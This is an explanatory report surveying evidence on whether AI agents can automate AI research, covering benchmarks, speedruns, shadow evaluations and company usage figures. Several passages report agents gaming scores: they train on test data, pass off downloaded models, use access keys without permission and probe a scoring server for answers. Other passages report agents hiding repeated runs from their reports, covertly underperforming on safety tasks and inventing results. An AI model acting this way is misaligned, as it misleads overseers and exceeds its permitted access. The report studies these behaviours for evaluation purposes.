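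Other ideas survived. When Claude Fable 5 could no longer find any single change that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each hurt alone but helped together. One retest late in its run led to a saving of 31 steps. To count as a record, a new version had to average a penalty below 3.27859 over eight complete training runs with different random starting points. Because that threshold is slightly below 3.28, the chance of passing by luck is about one in a thousand.

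### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs the loop on a population of programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system picks earlier programs from a database, and language models suggest changes. It compiles and scores each new version and adds only the best correct ones to the database. It also selects for variety, because a search that always builds on the highest-scoring program can get stuck on a design that no small change will improve.

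Neural networks spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, so a method that needs fewer multiplications is valuable. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 sizes of matrix, matched the best known method for 38 of them and beat it for 14. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications with the schoolbook method and 49 with a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

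AlphaEvolve has also contributed to more theoretical work. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns ω, a number that describes how quickly the work of multiplying matrices has to grow as they get larger. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one GPU and produced an upper bound on ω, which AlphaEvolve tried to lower. Rounding errors could have made a bound look better than it was, so a separate step recomputed everything in exact fractions. AlphaEvolve can therefore help with theoretical AI research if improvement can be measured exactly. But people had already turned the search for a bound into an optimisation problem, which was probably the more conceptual part of the work.

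Google's Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, which has in turn helped speed up Gemini's training. Google DeepMind (2025) used it to make a kernel, a small program that performs one heavily used calculation on a chip, 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also made a version of FlashAttention, a standard routine for computing attention, up to 32.5% faster. Google Cloud credits it with a better way of scheduling work in data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. This is a small example of recursive self-improvement, though a 1% saving in training time does little to help the next Gemini find further savings.

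### Speeding up the training of small models

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same exercise. The model gets code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

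The 52-fold speedup may not carry over to training real models because, as Anthropic notes, it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Gemini's training code presumably left much less, and AlphaEvolve cut its training time by 1%. We also don't know how far the researcher would have got with another week. Still, in eleven months Claude's results on this exercise went from slightly worse than what a skilled person achieves in several hours to far better.

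The nanoGPT speedrun is a harder test, because people have already removed most of the waste. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied the history of a track scored by training time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR attributes a factor of about 21 to contributions it rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released library, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ones. But the deeper ones can be worth more elsewhere. One contributor invented the Muon optimiser for the speedrun, and developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

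In 2025, agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun records even with detailed hints, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. By early 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to a random sample of recent human records. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

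Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on the optimiser track. They made about 10,000 training runs and took the lead for a time by reducing the number of steps to 2,930, against a human record of 2,990. But they relied heavily on what human contestants were publishing. In one phase, when Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about a hundred times, mostly to see what the agents were doing.

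The next month, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported the best results so far on three tasks. The company's system runs many lines of experiments at once, combines the promising ones and checks whether improvements came from luck or cheating. On the speedrun, it cut training time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. On a collection of 235 GPU kernels, it closed 18% of the gap between the previous best average score and an estimate of what the hardware allows. The third task was to train the best possible small language model in five minutes on one GPU. Dozens of people with hundreds of agents had reached a penalty of 0.9372 bits per byte of text, and Recursive's system reached 0.9109. It also beat their score, with 0.9344, when it had to start from a deliberately basic program. Recursive acknowledges that many of the techniques may already have been in the training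 data of the language models behind the system, so the results are better evidence that it can combine techniques than that it can invent them.

Records don't show what an improvement cost. In July 2026, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific speedrun contestants and estimated that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. It then ran six agents on the same problem with budgets of around $10,000 each. The agents achieved more than people would have for the same money only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,000 depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR retested their final programs, because the agents had mistaken lucky runs for improvements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, though modest compared with people's.

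METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. Someone who can reach only the low branches may pick faster than anyone else at first, but soon runs out of apples, and a second picker of the same height doesn't help. METR's older results are consistent with this explanation. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems from 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

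Prime Intellect's August experiment suggests that newer models can find harder improvements. It tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight powerful GPUs without internet access. The agents started with a method that took 3,290 steps. The human record had already fallen to 2,600, and the agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was.

| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours of work | Best result | Days of work | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
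|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day. GPT-5.6 Sol worked for six days and finished slightly behind where Fable 5 had been after one. Two runs of the same model differ by about 54 steps after a day, so Opus 5 and Kimi K3 are too close to rank, but Fable 5's lead is much larger than this difference. No model matched the human record. The comparison may slightly understate the agents' results, because the contest's organisers had accepted the starting program at 3,250 steps, while it passed Prime Intellect's stricter test only at 3,290. The human record also came from a community whose members could build on one another's ideas, while Fable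 5 got most of the way there in under nine days.

The winning changes were all familiar types. Some limited the size of the numbers in the model being trained, or of the adjustments to them. Others kept the adjustments large until later in training, or averaged the model's numbers over the last part of the run. Almost every AI system found the same ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments, so research judgement evidently matters even when a computer does the scoring. The stronger systems repeated borderline tests with three random starting points, returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed, and removed parts that had stopped helping. Weaker systems gave up on an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change because of bugs in its own code.

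None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this reflected a limit of the models or just the nature of the speedrun. People were finding new ideas on a very similar task, which is some evidence for a limit. In its history of the speedrun, METR classed a third of the records since January 2025 as new inventions. But people had over a year to find them, and METR's label includes much smaller novelties than a new method.

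### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

Anthropic's researchers have also applied the loop to the open AI safety problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied an analogous problem in which a weak language model takes the place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The stronger model usually did better than the weak one, but not as well as it would have done with correct labels.

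The standard measure is the share of this gap that a training method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap, a score of 0.5.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher and student models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher had half a billion adjustable numbers and the student four billion, so a training run took less than two hours. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, but could post findings to a shared forum and download the others' programs. The correct labels stayed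 on a separate server, which returned a score whenever an agent submitted predictions.

After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap. Computing and model access cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 23%. They probably worked far fewer than 800 hours, and they were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the result shows that $18,000 can buy a lot of progress on this kind of problem.

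Some of the agents' ideas surprised the researchers. One method, which recovered 75% of the gap, kept only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data. For instance, it favoured an example if other examples that the strong model treated as similar had the same label. Wen and colleagues describe this idea and some others as alien, though they could still understand all of them.

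In the more successful version of the experiment, people provided not only the problem and the score but also a different broad direction for each agent to explore. Without these directions, the agents quickly converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. But more detailed guidance hurt performance. Agents given a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could decide when to run a small preliminary test.

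The methods transferred only partly to other settings. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on new datasets, where the models had to judge answers to mathematics and coding problems. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved performance by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they applied it poorly, because they tried only one simple way of eliciting the model's preferences. But the agents' ideas also tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had worked with, so a method that recovers 97% of the gap in one small experiment may not improve a company's production models.

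### Post-training a base model

The tasks described so far each have one narrow goal. *PostTrainBench* (2026) covers a larger part of a developer's job, the post-training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, an agent gets a small base model, one GPU and ten hours. It has to find or create its own training data and choose its own methods, without starter code or human help. The final score averages results for four base models on seven tests. In March 2026 the best agent scored 23.2%, while the versions post-trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1%.

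Agents have improved since then. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The untrained model scored 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score to 36.5, and the developer's own version scored 44.8. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore achieved about four-fifths of the developer's improvement, although a score on one base model isn't directly comparable with the March average over four.

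The average combines very different results. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 93.5 on a test of calling software tools correctly, compared with 84 for the developer's version. On a test of general conversation, it scored 13.6 and the developer's scored 49.2. Tool calls have a fixed format, which a model may be able to learn from a few hours of training on suitable examples. A good conversational assistant has to handle whatever users bring up, and its developers had much more than ten hours and one GPU.

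Some developers now train models on tasks like these. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces large numbers of post-training tasks and trains a model on records of agents' attempts at them. This should raise scores, but it will also make them harder to interpret. As METR warns about its own measure, a model that has practised on a particular problem will look better at research in general than it is.

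### Raising the score without solving the problem

A score only approximates the quality of the work, so agents can raise it without doing the work any better. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* notes that it can make the work worse. In *PostTrainBench*, agents sometimes trained their model on the test questions. Others downloaded a finished assistant and submitted it as their own, or generated training data with access keys they had found and had no permission to use.

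The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment were more inventive. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could label the data without the weak teacher. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also got correct labels from the scoring server by submitting their predictions, changing one and submitting them again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found others. So for the main experiment they used the preference data, which was harder to exploit, and they tested the resulting methods on other datasets.

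Even without cheating, an agent can mistake chance for progress. If it tries a hundred useless changes and the score is noisy, some will look like improvements. This happened to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in METR's experiment. Even the 97% result may be partly due to selection, because the agents could submit an unlimited number of times to the test that produced their final score.

Better verifiers help prevent cheating. In earlier speedrun experiments, models abused the number of samples to pass Prime Intellect's statistical test. For the August runs, Prime Intellect fixed the random starting points and locked the program that checked the results, and an independent monitor then found no cheating in hundreds of reports. The stronger agents also became careful about noise. Prime Intellect had given them a slightly inflated estimate of it, and in 62 of about 100 runs they measured it themselves.

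### Which parts of AI research have this form

These tasks suit machines largely because the experiments are fast. If an experiment takes five minutes, one GPU can complete 288 a day, and an agent can read each result as soon as it arrives. Training a large model may take three months, which leaves time for only four runs a year, so choosing the right experiment matters much more than writing code quickly.

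Exact feedback also helps when theory is weak, because an agent can drop a bad idea without knowing why the argument for it failed. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, Kimi K3 redesigned a step inside Muon that is meant to bring certain numbers close to 1. The standard version could miss by up to 32%, while the new one missed by less than 0.1% in precise arithmetic. The obvious theoretical argument was that this would help, but the training run came out slightly worse, with a penalty of 3.289 instead of 3.287.

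A computer can score the results of a good deal of AI research. Kernels, optimisers and the cost of running a finished model all have natural scores, and so does post-training aimed at a particular test. In Anthropic's view, most progress in AI consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. The history of the speedrun supports this, since most of the gains came from modest ideas.

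Some AI research is harder for a computer to score. METR points out that nobody may know whether a new pretraining method works on the largest models until a company has spent millions of dollars on computing. Researchers use small experiments as a substitute, but some of the most valuable ideas help more as models get larger, so they can look unimpressive in a small experiment. Muon shows that a small contest can produce a method that works on large models, though the failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a high score doesn't guarantee this.

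Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in safety research to move from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can optimize without exploiting them. No verifier can score that design work directly, because doing so would require already knowing whether a measure captures what people care about. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue the same of other parts of research judgement, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question.

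## How well do AI systems do research when no automatic score exists?

When no program can score a piece of research, people have to judge it, which is slow and expensive, and they often disagree. A timer can score ten thousand training runs in two weeks, while an expert may need days to work out whether one paper's conclusions follow from its experiments. It may take years to find out whether the paper's question was worth asking.

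Testers also have to keep the answer away from the AI system. If they use a question with a published answer, the paper may be in the model's pretraining data, or the model may find it on the web. But few people know enough to grade an answer to a new question. A paper's appearance is also weak evidence about the work behind it, because an agent can easily produce a tidy-looking paper.

Researchers have tried several ways around these problems. They have mostly found that agents can do nearly all the engineering in an open-ended project, but are usually much worse than a good researcher at choosing what to do next.

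### Blind peer review

The obvious test is to send an AI system's papers to the same reviewers who judge papers by humans. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* with The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities.

The AI Scientist generates ideas within a field that the user names. For each idea, a language model writes a title, a rationale and an experiment plan. The system then searches a database of papers and discards ideas too similar to existing work. To run experiments, one version of the system modifies a working program that people supply, and the other writes its own program from scratch. The second version tries many variations of its code and carries the best one forward through four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the planned experiments, and removing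 parts of the method to see which ones matter. The system uses notes from its experiments to fill in a blank conference template section by section, and it runs 20 rounds of searches for papers to cite. Finally, an automated reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a verdict.

Lu and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on real decisions from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. On papers from 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training, it had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers. Tossing a coin would score 50%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a comparable test at NeurIPS, another leading conference. However, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, which makes it too lenient to screen the output of a system that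 produces many weak papers.

For the blind test, the team submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop on interesting negative results. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which was enough to pass, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not pass. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances. The team thought that one paper met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's.

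A single acceptance would be weak evidence even at a stricter venue. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each of twenty papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one is accepted.

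Lu and colleagues avoided that problem by using only one venue and reporting all three results. However, people picked the most promising outputs at each stage before submission. The team replies that without this filtering the system would have written the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is true, but someone would then have had to find the good papers, and telling good work from bad is a large part of research judgement. By the strict definition, the system was therefore not yet an automated AI researcher, however good the papers were.

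### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the research question better than a conference reviewer would. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent tries to answer the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the result. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the problem.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's persona could be broken down into separate traits that people could measure, and control by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new records differ from the examples it has been given. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect a fall in accuracy without using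 the correct answers for the new records, and would ignore harmless changes in the data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, a separate allowance for GPUs and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents and ask several AI tools to review its drafts. The researchers intervened three times: to fix a software bug, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft.

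The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. David Africa, one of the persona researchers, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

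The agents did some things well. Their literature searches impressed both graders, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human teams had started with. The graders were also interested in a finding by the persona agent: training a model on narrow examples of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but training it only on the style of such answers did not. The agents had little trouble with the engineering, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because a directory was missing.

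The agents couldn't tell when they had properly answered a question. They dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after testing them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as findings. A human researcher would have known that a top conference wouldn't accept such weak evidence.

The agents also responded to criticism with little creativity. In fifteen rounds of review, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. One of the AI reviews included a complaint about "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". Africa noticed that the persona agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting each time it discarded one.

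A researcher without a new idea can still abandon a bad approach and start again, but the agents never did. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and kept its negative conclusion for the remaining four-plus days. It often started fresh agents for other purposes, but never to try the problem again without knowledge of the failed attempts.

The agents used their resources just as poorly. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour. The agents also followed their instructions less closely over time. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, and both papers exceeded a nine-page limit, which would have got them rejected without review.

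The agents showed no sign of reward hacking. They dropped attractive early claims when the evidence went against them. They also caught five cases in which their helper agents had invented or misreported results.

To check whether the agent software had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's software for agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It managed its budget badly in a different way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. But it found a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, while Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

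### How much the two rejections show

Two projects are a very small sample, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. They chose questions typical of a top conference, and agents might do better on more incremental ones. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had their own answers to the same questions. Both facts could have made them harsher, but probably not enough to lower an acceptable paper's score to 1 out of 6. The AI reviewers had no competing answers of their own, and they made many of the same criticisms. But a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have agreed with the graders, and the AI reviewers weren't tested on a good paper, so we can't tell whether they can distinguish good papers from bad ones.

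The agents also could not report failure without writing a paper, which may be why the TabPFN agent presented its failure as a negative result. The requirement explains the final paper better than the early mistakes, since the agent still had days left to try something else.

The human authors spent months on their papers, which could make the comparison unfair, but the agents faced only one question from each paper and left much of their allowance unused. The graders mainly complained about badly chosen experiments, and a longer run might only have produced more of these. More thinking did help, though, because in trial runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the graders.

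Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, which could have influenced how they chose the questions and interpreted the logs. They disclose this, and they published the reviews and most of the records. Twelve collaborators also recorded predictions in advance. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, so rejection was not seen as certain. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or just stuck to their early conclusions.

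The most serious limitation now is that the models tested, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are no longer the best available. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 at full strength because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the work with Fable 5 and Opus 5. For now, the evidence about newer models comes from other kinds of test.

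### Reinventing a training method

Inventing a method is an open-ended task even when a computer can measure how well the method works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an evaluation in which agents try to invent a technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

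On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But the method slowed down training, and part of the gain came from lucky runs. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out the lucky runs, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. The agents in the shadow evaluations had been much more honest, possibly because, unlike the InnovationEval agents, they had no score to raise.

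The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, which should have made the task easier for them. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, without citing its source. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper. Some of the difficulty must therefore lie in getting a known idea to work and not abandoning it too early.

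Agents have done better at recovering smaller insights. *METR*, an online profile of the organization, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning task, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement these insights. But METR also found that Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

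### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research articles, planning research projects and running a pilot experiment. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

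The best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean two-thirds of the work is ready to automate. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

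In a pilot experiment on other language models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher who saw so many empty answers would have suspected the set-up first.

In November, Hong (2026) reported Epoch AI's results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. If this round is comparable with the previous one, the top score rose by 17 points in about a month. But none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. They came closest on the analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

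On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Relying on first attempts looks much like the early commitment that Kirgis and colleagues saw in Opus 4.8, so at least that failure persists in newer models. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference would seriously handicap an automated AI researcher, which has to notice when its work isn't good enough before it can improve it.

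These tests can also understate what models can do, since OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on some safety research.

### Testing judgement by itself

A whole project mixes research judgement with coding, writing and luck. Some researchers have therefore tried to test single decisions.

*When AI builds itself* compares the next step Claude proposed with the one an Anthropic researcher took at 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Claude's step was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance would typically shift each figure by about four points, so 51% can't be distinguished from a coin toss, but 64% is clearly better than one.

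The sample favours Claude, however, because it includes only moments when the researcher made a poor choice. It leaves out the times when the researcher chose well and Claude might have suggested something worse, so a good result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall. The improvement between the two dates is more informative, since both models had the same advantage. It suggests that Claude is getting better at noticing when a researcher is about to waste time, which would be useful to a human team.

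Predicting the results of experiments is another part of judgement, since a researcher who predicts well wastes less compute. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the outcomes of earlier comparisons, let it look up related papers, and asked it which of two research ideas with the same goal would score better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time. On the full test, which covered more fields, it was right 77% of the time.

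The experts did no better than chance, so the result shows how hard such predictions are as well as how good the system is. Leading models without the special training also did no better than chance, even when they could look up the same papers, which suggests that training can improve at least this kind of judgement. But the system only had to choose between two ideas that somebody had already thought worth testing, while a researcher also has to come up with the ideas and decide whether the benchmarks measure anything important.

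Language models are good at coming up with ideas that sound new. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had experts review ideas by people and by a language model without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a randomly assigned idea, which took them over a hundred hours. When other experts reviewed the finished projects, the scores of the AI ideas had fallen much further than those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

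A good idea can fail because of details that a one-page proposal leaves out. For example, a suitable dataset may not exist, or a simple baseline may already solve the problem. Experts who read only the proposal can miss these problems too, so studies that ask people to rate ideas on paper probably overestimate the value of AI ideas. The models in these two studies are old, but rating ideas on paper still has this weakness.

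In a more recent study from political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Political science has few fast experiments, so it may be a poor guide to AI research, but METR (2026) saw a similar pattern in AI research in June. Given an open-ended research task, Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise, though it solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

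### Will training supply research judgement?

AI researchers disagree about whether models will learn judgement with training, as they learned coding, or whether current methods teach it badly.

The trend favours the optimists, since Claude's results on Anthropic's detours and the top score at Epoch AI both rose within months. Hall and Myers cite an analysis which concludes that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results at Epoch AI, and it refers to "experimental research taste", which may cover choosing the next experiment but not choosing the problem. Lu and colleagues write more generally that machine learning systems which work badly at first have often surpassed people within a few years. They add that it is unclear how far AI systems can produce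 ideas that resemble the great conceptual leaps in science.

Developers could plausibly also use AI reviews to train agents' judgement. Models seem better at criticising research than at doing it, since the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations found faults that the agents couldn't fix. If the reviews are reliable, using them as scores for reinforcement learning would teach agents to do work that the reviewers approve of.

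Sceptics can answer that a model can win approval without doing better research. The agents in the shadow evaluations already responded to criticism by hedging their claims until nobody could call them false, and training against an AI reviewer might make them better at this. The automated reviewer in The AI Scientist accepted half of the papers it should have rejected, so training a model to win its approval would do little to push the model past that low standard. Expert grades are more trustworthy but scarce. At the price of the shadow evaluations, a thousand graded projects would cost about $3 million in model credits, which a large AI company could easily afford. But they would also take thousands of days of work by people who know each question well, and there may not be enough such people with time to spare.

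Developers could score research ideas by the results of experiments instead of anyone's opinion. Si, Yang and colleagues tried this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), where a language model proposed ideas, an automated system carried them out, and the results served as scores for reinforcement learning. The model's average idea improved, but its best ideas did not, because it settled on simple changes that worked reliably. One excellent research idea can be worth more than many safe ones, so rewarding the average may teach a model poor judgement. Developers might be able to fix this by rewarding variety, or a model's best attempt out of many.

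AI systems may also be worse at learning on the job than human researchers, who acquire judgement from a few projects, partly by remembering what went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment at Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and could write down lessons for themselves, yet did not improve. An agent that can't learn from 30 games may have to rely on judgement acquired in training, which would put it at a disadvantage on problems unlike any in its training data.

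Progress on scored tasks has not yet settled whether AI systems could automate AI research. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a computer can check, but still thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. Research judgement may matter less than the sceptics suppose. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than raising well-defined scores. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from making systems larger and fixing what breaks, agents with mediocre judgement could do much of that work. They would help less in finding an alternative to that approach, which is the kind of problem an AI theorist works on.

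## How much AI research do AI systems already do inside the companies that build them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. At both companies, agents now run for more hours than staff work, and at Anthropic they write most of the code. People still choose the problems and often step in while the agents work. Most of the figures measure the agents' activity, because that is much easier to count than research progress. Outsiders can check few of the figures, and Toner and colleagues say the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

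### OpenAI's figures

The AI research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is meant to handle even some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI still aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI measured how widely its research staff use agents by adding up the agents' running time and converting it into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes managers and the people who maintain the infrastructure. The 3.1 ratio doesn't mean that agents do three-quarters of the research, because an agent can run all night, and an hour it spends on a dead end counts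 as much as an hour in which it finds an important bug.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of agents, but the supply of computing power also grew a lot over the same period, and researchers with more GPUs would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

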